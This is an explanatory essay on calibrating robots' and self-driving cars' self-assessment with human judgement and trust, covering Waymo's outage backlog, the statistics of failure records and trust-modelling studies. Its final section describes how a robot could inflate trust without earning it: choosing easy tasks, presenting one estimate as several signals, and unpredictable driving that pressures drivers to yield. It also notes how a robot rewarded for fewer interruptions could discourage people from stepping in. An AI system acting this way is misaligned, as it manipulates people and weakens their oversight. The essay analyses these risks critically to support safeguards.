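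Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. Three days after a power cut, the company said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut. But the cut had also caused a sharp rise in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

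Requests for help are much harder to handle when many cars make them for the same reason than when each car makes them independently. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving, each has a 1% chance of requesting help in any minute, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, about 10 arrive each minute, and the number exceeds 20 in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 minutes, so the staff have ample capacity.

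Then the lights go out, and each car's chance of asking for help in a given minute rises fourfold, to 4%. The 1,000 cars now send 40 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 20, so the queue grows. It stops growing when about 500 cars are waiting, because the other 500 send only 20 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 25 minutes for an answer. Half the fleet has stopped, even though every car is working as its designers intended.

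Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warns of the danger when cars lose contact with remote staff. KnowNo's guarantee, described earlier, assumes that a person answers every question correctly. On a road, the person must also answer before the stationary car becomes a hazard. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

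During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that by January 2026 Waymo was rolling out an update to give the fleet more information about regional power cuts. This addresses the shared cause of the cars' requests, because a car with this information can expect dark traffic signals and may not need to ask a person about each one. But if the update only made cars less likely to ask, some would go ahead where a person would have stopped them.

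### What the records leave out

Serious failures of deployed vehicles are rare, so a record without one is limited evidence of reliability. If a robot's true failure rate were 1%, its chance of completing 300 independent trips without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a record therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trips without a failure, so showing that failures happen less than once in a million trips takes about 3 million trips without one. By the same reasoning, 40 trials without a false recovery in *RoboMonitor* are consistent with a false recovery rate of up to about 7%.

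High confidence is very hard to check with only a few hundred trips. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.5% of the time has a 22% chance. If both report 99.9%, the second fails five times as often as its reported figure implies, but 300 trips without a failure can't reliably distinguish them. The trips must also be independent, and 300 runs along one street in a dry week give little evidence of how a robot will perform in fog.

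Crash records have the opposite bias, because they start from failures. To evaluate a warning system, an engineer needs to know about four kinds of trip:

| | The car would have failed | The car would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The driver takes over, and there is usually no crash to report | The driver takes over for no reason |
| No warning | A crash, which an investigator may examine | An uneventful trip that nobody examines |

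The nine Tesla incidents belong mainly in the lower left cell, along with cases where the warning came too late. They can show that the software misses some dangerous conditions, but not what share it misses, because that requires counting the successful warnings in the upper left cell, and those don't result in crashes. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are all successes, so they don't give a success rate, and they don't show how confident each car was.

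The two cells in the top row are also hard to separate, because nobody sees what the car would have done after a takeover. Suppose drivers take over in 40 of 1,000 trips and the car completes the other 960. Its success rate without help could be anywhere from 96% to 100%. If it reported an average confidence of 98%, it might be anywhere from 2 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident. An engineer can replay the 40 takeovers in a simulator, but the answer then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

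Takeovers also depend on the driver. If takeovers become less frequent over a year, the car may have improved, or its drivers may have stopped paying attention. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes using interventions to estimate which robot movements people find predictable, but treats the result as a proxy that depends on the people, the context and how they give feedback. It also recommends reporting rare and extreme behaviour separately, since one unexplained lunge can matter more than many normal runs.

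The company that operates or sells the machine usually holds the data, and its records may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes for part of the period.

Requests for help could be more informative than takeovers, because the machine can record its intended action before anyone answers. If staff approve 95 of every 100 proposed actions unchanged, the machine is probably requesting help too often, unless staff are approving everything out of habit. The operator could check this by having a second person review a random sample without seeing the first answer. The sample should include occasions when the machine was confident and did not request help, since its most dangerous mistakes may be among them.

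## Combining the robot's self-assessment with human judgement

When a reviewer answers without seeing the machine's answer, combining the two judgements can give a better result than either one alone. Engineers combine a robot's self-assessment with human judgement to estimate more accurately whether the robot will succeed, and to bring the person's trust into line with that estimate so that they take over the right runs. A system can achieve either aim without the other. For example, the person may ignore an accurate combined forecast, or a persuasive display may lead them to trust a wrong one.

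### Two signals about the same run

Suppose that the delivery robot completes 70% of its runs. Before each run its software reports "confident" or "not confident", and an observer who has looked at the robot and the street approves the run or doesn't. Past records give these rates:

- The robot reports "confident" before 90% of its successes and 60% of its failures.
- The observer approves 80% of the runs that succeed and 40% of those that fail.

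Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. Before either signal, the odds of success are 7 to 3. Each positive signal multiplies these odds by its rate before successes divided by its rate before failures. This ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for the robot and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the observer. If both signals are positive, the odds are 7/3 × 1.5 × 2 = 7, which is a probability of 7/8, or 0.875.

| Robot | Observer | Share of runs | Chance of success |
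|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Approves | 58% | 0.875 |
| Confident | Doesn't approve | 23% | 0.54 |
| Not confident | Approves | 10% | 0.54 |
| Not confident | Doesn't approve | 9% | 0.16 |

Combining the robot's self-assessment with the observer's judgement ranks runs better than using either alone. The AUROC is 0.65 for the robot, 0.70 for the observer and 0.77 for the combination.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent given the outcome. Among both the successful runs and the failures, the observer must approve equally often whether or not the robot was confident. If the observer just repeats the robot's report, the chance of success after a "confident" report and an approval is the same as after the report alone, 0.63/0.81, or about 0.78. A dispatcher who still multiplies the odds by 2 for the approval gets 0.875, which is nearly 10 percentage points too high.

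Most observers are somewhere between these extremes, and the separate track records of the robot and the observer don't show where. With the rates above, the success rate when both signals are positive could be anything from about 80% to 100%. It is 100% if the two signals are never both positive for an attempt that fails. In the worst case, the robot was confident about every failure that the observer approves. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a more general result by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining two judges generally can't be more accurate than both if it uses only their overall accuracies.

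Some methods assume that the person's and the machine's errors are independent, because this makes the data much easier to collect. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes one by Kerrigan and colleagues, which learns about the machine from one set of cases and about the person from another. Separate sets can't show how often both are wrong about the same case. To measure this for a robot, someone has to record both judgements on the same runs, preferably taking the observer's first so that the robot's report can't influence it.

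### Counting the same evidence twice

People tend to treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent, an error known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this error makes a machine's advice harmful. In the paper's model, a person and a machine each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues about it. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but ignores the overlap.

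Even a weak machine's advice helps if the overlap is below one half, but above that the machine has to be strong enough to make up for the double counting. In the model, the strength of evidence is its precision, the inverse of its variance. Suppose that the person already has two thirds of the machine's clues, and that the person's clues and general background knowledge each have a precision of 1. By the formulas of Amin and colleagues, the person's mean squared error without advice is 0.50. Advice from a machine with a precision of 0.5 lowers the error to 0.48 if the person allows for the overlap, but raises it to 0.51 if the person doesn't. In the second case, the advice starts to help at a precision of 0.67, and above 1.11 the machine does better alone than the person does with its advice.

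They argue that a better machine doesn't reduce the overlap if it uses the same information, whereas a new kind of sensor might. The overlap also depends on what the person can observe. An operator who watches through the robot's own camera shares most of its evidence and is blinded by the same glare, while one standing on the pavement may notice ice that the camera doesn't show.

Independent evidence matters most for rare events. In one of their examples, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Someone flagged once has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, while someone flagged twice independently has an 83% chance. Two independent warnings about a rare robot failure would be just as informative. If both came from the same blurred image, the second would leave the chance of failure at 6.5%.

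This result is theoretical, and real people may not neglect overlap as completely as the person in the model does. But Amin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which a machine's predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse under some conditions.

### How much a formula can gain

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how far human and machine judgements overlap. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers of two judges at a time, estimating the correlation between the judges instead of assuming they were independent.

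On the least distorted photographs, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. In the paper's model, combining two equally good judges with correlation ρ multiplies the separation between right and wrong answers by √(2/(1 + ρ)). The gain is 41% for uncorrelated judges, 20% at a correlation of 0.4 and 8% at 0.7. If all are about equally accurate, adding a person to a machine therefore helps more than adding a second, similar machine.

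Using confidence also made the combined answers more accurate. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the person's and the machine's labels gave the right answer 64% of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 69%, adding the machine's instead raised it to 71%, and adding both raised it to 72%. These figures come from a version that did not correct for each judge's typical mistakes.

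A person and a machine together did better than both a pair of people and a pair of machines only when the person and the machine had fairly similar accuracy on their own. A much weaker partner adds too many errors, even if they differ from the stronger partner's errors.

A simpler method seems to work about as well. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) turn each judgement into a number whose sign shows the chosen answer and whose size shows the confidence. They then use logistic regression to find a weight for each judge. They tested this on the earlier study's data on distorted photographs, and on a new task in which 171 neuroscientists and three language models had to tell real study results from altered ones. The machines did better than the people on the neuroscience task and mostly did so on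 the photographs, but adding a person improved every team of machines on both tasks.

When Yáñez and colleagues gave every answer the same confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped on the neuroscience task. Ignoring confidence did no harm on the photographs. The researchers deliberately left out the best language models, because a person can add little to a much better model. The language models they used belong to the Llama 2 family, which is now several generations old, so the gain from adding a person on the neuroscience task would probably be smaller today.

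None of these experiments combined a robot's forecast of its own success with an observer's forecast, but the regression could easily be adapted to do so. It would take the two stated probabilities, converted to log odds, and produce a new probability. Fitting the weights to past runs would keep the formula from counting the same evidence twice if the observer mostly repeated the robot, and would correct some of the overconfidence in both forecasts. Suitable data would be hard to get, because the fit needs runs on which the robot and the observer disagreed, including some failures, which are scarce.

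### When a person does the combining

In most workplaces, a person sees the machine's answer and then decides, without using a formula to combine the two judgements. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that experiments typically fail to find that such pairs perform better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a machine's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the machine's in only three of the seven. If clinicians never change an answer that the machine agrees with, then to beat both they must be right more than half of the time when they keep their own answer against the machine's, and more than half of the time when they switch to the machine's.

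Two of the studies show the difference. In one, clinicians used endoscopy videos to judge the risk of bleeding, and in the other they classified lesions in the colon and rectum. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Bleeding risk | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' first answers correct | 73% | 77% |
| Machine's answers correct | 83% | 73% |
| Final answers correct | 78% | 80% |
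| Correct after keeping own answer against the machine's | 39% | 79% |
| Correct after switching to the machine's answer | 83% | 60% |

Clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies relied too little on the machine, which was more accurate than they were in all four. Those who were wrong at first rejected its correct answer 66% of the time, while those who were right at first switched to its wrong answer only 14% of the time. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, suggest the opposite of the problem they describe in these studies, a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine gradually makes people less willing to correct it.

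The same test works for a robot's supervisor. If most of the runs that the supervisor cancels despite a "confident" report from the robot would have succeeded, the team would do better by following the report. To find out, the team has to let some of those runs go ahead, which is reasonable when the robot is sorting parcels but not when it is performing surgery.

### Matching trust to self-assessment

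Warmsley and colleagues tried to adjust people's reliance directly, through requests for help. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, each worked with two image classifiers, both of which labelled 80% of the images correctly. One classifier used its largest output probability as its confidence, while the other had a second network trained to predict whether the label was right.

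Each session had 50 images. For each image, the classifier indicated whether it needed assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. The participant then saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their overall trust in the classifier so far. The team scored 100 points for an image if the participant took over when the classifier was wrong or didn't intervene when it was right, and no points otherwise.

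The two rounds of the experiment, with eight people each, used different rules for requesting help:

- In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold fell by 5 points if the participant ignored a request and rose by 5 if they took over without one.
- In the second round, one network predicted the participant's trust from the classifier's accuracy and confidence and from whether the participant had gone along with its requests. Another network used the predicted trust and the current confidence to predict whether the participant would help, and this decided whether to ask.

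Trust was 34% higher with trained self-assessment in the first round and 52% higher in the second. Reliance improved significantly in both. These are the first round's averages per session:

| | Output probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors that nobody corrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Each classifier made about 10 errors in 50 images. With trained self-assessment, participants therefore caught between 7 and 8 errors instead of about 5, while taking over about 12 images instead of 15.

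The gain in accuracy follows from the drop in uncorrected errors, so it isn't a separate finding. With 4.75 errors left among 50 images, accuracy is 90.5%, and with 2.37 it is 95.3%, so participants must have correctly labelled almost every image they took over. The pictures were clear and showed one object each, so people could probably have been more accurate than both teams by labelling all 50 themselves, and the benefit of self-assessment was that it saved them effort.

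### What the experiment leaves open

The study had only sixteen participants, all of whom had experience with AI and autonomous systems. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that people without that background may respond differently. They also point out that the task didn't change over time and that participants could review every result. A supervisor of several robots, by contrast, has other work to do and misses many outcomes.

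In the second round, the trust predictor's typical error was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But one of its inputs was whether the classifier had actually been right, which a robot in use often wouldn't know. A delivery robot, for example, may not know whether it left the parcel at the right door. An overconfident robot that used its own estimate of success instead would also overestimate how much its users trust it.

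The experiment doesn't show that predicting trust helped. Within each round, both classifiers used the same rule for requesting help, so comparing them tests only the quality of the self-assessment. Testing the trust predictor would require a group whose classifier had the same self-assessment but ignored trust. Comparing the two rounds isn't a substitute, because the participants and the decision rule changed along with the predictor.

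The comparison may also overstate the trained network's advantage. Raw output probabilities tend to be too high, so they will seldom fall below a 50% threshold, even if they rank the classifier's labels well. Platt scaling might have narrowed the gap without a second network.

A worse problem with the first round's threshold rule is that it learns from what the person does, not from whether the person was right. A tired participant who ignores ten requests in a row lowers the threshold from 50% to zero, and the classifier stops sending requests. The second round's rule has a similar weakness because it depends on whether the person is likely to help, and the people least inclined to check a machine may be the ones who most need a reminder.

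The trust rating also doesn't show whether the extra trust was justified, because it can't separate trust in the classifier's accuracy from trust in it as a partner. The classifiers were equally accurate, so participants who understood the question as "how often is it right?" should have rated them equally. The one with trained self-assessment did deserve more trust as a partner, because its requests for help were more useful. The reliance figures are better evidence that the extra trust was justified, since unnecessary takeovers and uncorrected errors both fell.

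### Trust in both directions

A trust predictor trained on one task can't forecast whether someone who trusts a car in a car park will also trust it at a busy junction. *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model that covers several tasks. It can predict a person's trust in a robot, or calculate a robot's "artificial trust" in a person, which is the estimated probability that the person will succeed at a task.

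The model gives each capability a level from 0 to 1. A task requires a level r, and the person or robot doing it has a level c. For one capability, the chance of success is

[1 / (1 + e^(β(r − c)))]^ζ

which rises as c exceeds r. The parameter β sets how steeply it rises, and ζ adjusts the shape of the curve. For several capabilities, the model multiplies the chances. Since nobody knows c exactly, trust is the average of the result over everything the observer thinks c could be.

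For a robot's calculations, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues make β so large that the chance jumps from 0 to 1 where c equals r. The robot starts with no information, so it treats every level between a lower limit l = 0 and an upper limit u = 1 as equally likely. A success raises l to the level that the task required, and a failure lowers u to it. (An outcome that contradicts the current limits widens them instead.) Trust for a new task is then

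- 1 if r is at or below l;
- (u − r) / (u − l) if r is between l and u;
- 0 if r is at or above u.

For example, a remote operator succeeds at a task that requires 0.4 in steering and 0.2 in attention, then fails at one that requires 0.8 and 0.7. A new task requires 0.5 and 0.3. The robot's trust is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.75 for steering and (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.8 for attention. Multiplying them gives an overall trust of 0.6.

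These updates are crude, because the failure lowers both upper limits even if the operator steered perfectly and only missed a warning light. One unlucky failure also sets the robot's trust to 0 for every more demanding task, until a success at one of them widens the range again. With a longer record, the robot can choose the limits that best fit the observed success rates, which reduces the effect of any single accident.

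Azevedo-Sa and colleagues ran an online study with 284 people to test the model's predictions of human trust. Participants rated how much sensing and processing each of four driving tasks required. They then watched short videos of a simulated automated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated their trust that it would succeed at the fourth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.196. A model that compared the tasks' written descriptions had an error of 0.220, and one that didn't distinguish between tasks had an error of 0.280.

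An error of 0.196 is still more than one step on the seven-point scale that participants used. The comparison also somewhat favours the new model, because only that model received the participants' ratings of the tasks. According to the paper, collecting these ratings is a burden in practice.

There is less evidence for the calculation of the robot's trust in people. The paper tested it only in a simulation with made-up tasks and two unnamed capabilities, where the estimates approached the true capability levels as observations accumulated. This confirms that the calculation can recover levels set in the simulation. But the simulation kept those levels constant, while a real operator's capability changes with fatigue and practice.

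When a team decides whether a robot or a person should do a task, the right comparison is between the robot's measured success rate and the person's. If the model worked in both directions, the team could compare its two estimates instead, but the estimate of human trust only predicts what people believe about the robot. A system that assigned tasks based on that trust would repeat people's mistakes.

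### Showing cues only when trust is off

A constant confidence display demands attention, and people may stop reading it. Some systems therefore show a cue only when they detect that a person trusts the machine too much or too little. As Warmsley and colleagues describe, Okamura and Yamada (2020) detect over-trust when a person wrongly expects the machine to do a task better than they would, and under-trust when the person wrongly expects it to do worse. Giving cues at those moments improved trust and team performance.

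Pred-RC, a method from Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), estimates how likely a person is to rely on the machine with a cue and without it before deciding whether to show the cue. The system shows the cue if it would make reliance more likely and the machine will probably succeed. Suppose a user would leave a run to the robot with a probability of 0.5 without a cue and 0.8 with one. If the robot has a 95% chance of success, the cue is worth showing. If the user would leave the run to the robot anyway, the cue is unnecessary. According to Warmsley and colleagues, the method reduced the number of cues while avoiding over-reliance and under-reliance.

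Both methods depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's chance of success. In the first section's example, the delivery robot overestimated its success rate by even more than its users did, so a mismatch detector that relied on the robot's figure would classify the users as trusting the robot too little and encourage them to rely on it even more. Also, when cues are selective, a user who sees none can't tell whether the robot is confident or whether the software has predicted that a cue would make no difference.

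### Planning around the user's trust

A robot can also influence trust through its choice of actions. Warmsley and colleagues describe a table-clearing robot by Chen and colleagues (2018) that uses a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a planning model like the doughnut truck's, except that the planner has to infer a part of the state it can't observe, which here is the person's trust. The robot chooses actions to maximise the team's performance, and it learned to clear low-risk objects while trust was low and high-risk ones once trust was high.

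Moving the low-risk objects first makes sense for the team because it lets the person see how the robot performs before it handles a fragile one. If the robot reaches for a fragile object too early, the person may stop it even though it would have succeeded. How much the person should learn from the earlier moves depends on how similar the objects are, but a planner that models only trust would not necessarily account for that similarity.

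### Trust that the robot hasn't earned

The main objection to all these methods is that a robot that can predict trust can also raise it without performing any better. The table-clearing order could do this if the high-risk objects are also harder to handle. By the capability formula, an observer with no information gives the robot a 0.2 chance of succeeding at a task that requires a capability of 0.8, and any number of successes at tasks that require 0.2 raises that chance only to (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. People may generalise far more from easy successes. In the drone game by Xie and colleagues, players changed their opinion of the drone's fire-fighting after seeing it only search.

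A robot could also exploit double counting. It might show "confident" on a screen, announce it aloud and repeat it in a written summary, all based on a single calculation. A user who took these for three independent signals would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach 89% instead of 78%, even though each report was honest on its own. Amin and colleagues cite a proof by Levy and colleagues (2022) that a persuader can fully exploit correlation neglect to manipulate beliefs.

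*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot car that plans how to change what other drivers believe about it. The work starts from the observation that drivers take advantage of a robot car that always gives way. The car's controller estimates how far another driver expects it to yield. It can then either behave predictably and accommodate the driver, to preserve trust, or keep the driver uncertain so that the driver yields. An adaptive version switches to the second mode if fewer than 60% of recent merges have succeeded or if the driver has come to expect the car to give way.

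Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each version. On a seven-point scale, their median trust that the car would behave safely was 5 for the predictable version, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the adaptive one. The adaptive version made drivers yield about as effectively as the unpredictable one. All three versions had the same built-in limit on collision risk, so much of the difference in trust probably came from how predictable and accommodating the car seemed. The lower trust in the unpredictable and adaptive versions suggests that people notice this kind of pressure to yield, although 20 merges in a laboratory can't show whether they would in ordinary traffic.

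Warmsley and colleagues reply that trust increased as a by-product of helping people rely on the classifier at the right times. They say their goal isn't to inflate trust, since that could cause over-reliance later. Their first-round figures support this, because unnecessary takeovers and uncorrected errors both fell. If trust had risen indiscriminately, people would have intervened less on every kind of image, so unnecessary takeovers would have fallen but uncorrected errors would have risen. Researchers could apply the same test to any system said to improve trust, provided that someone other than the machine has recorded the outcomes.

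Another response is to change the robot's goal. Chen and colleagues' robot maximises the team's performance, so misplaced trust that leads to a broken glass counts against it. This is a safeguard if the robot can estimate its chance of breaking the glass. An overconfident robot predicts that trust will help the team when it will harm it, and a reward that penalises interruptions gives the robot a further incentive to discourage people from stepping in.

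Mun and colleagues argue for deliberately influencing people's beliefs. People adapt to a robot whatever it does, so a planner that ignores its effect on their beliefs still changes them, and it performs worse as drivers learn to exploit it. That is a fair argument for modelling beliefs, but it doesn't justify every way of changing them. The car gains its advantage by making its intentions harder to read, and the other drivers never agreed to work with it.

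It is easier to restrict the ways a robot can influence its user's trust than to restrict the influence itself. Designers could let the robot change trust only by giving accurate information, such as calibrated forecasts, requests for help and its record on similar tasks. They could rule out apologies timed to prevent a takeover, easy tasks chosen to build trust and one estimate presented as several. Such a rule would reduce performance somewhat in cases like the table-clearing one, where starting with low-risk objects may be sensible for other reasons. But it would give an auditor something definite to check, because the robot's log records what it displayed and when, whereas the effect on trust has to be estimated.
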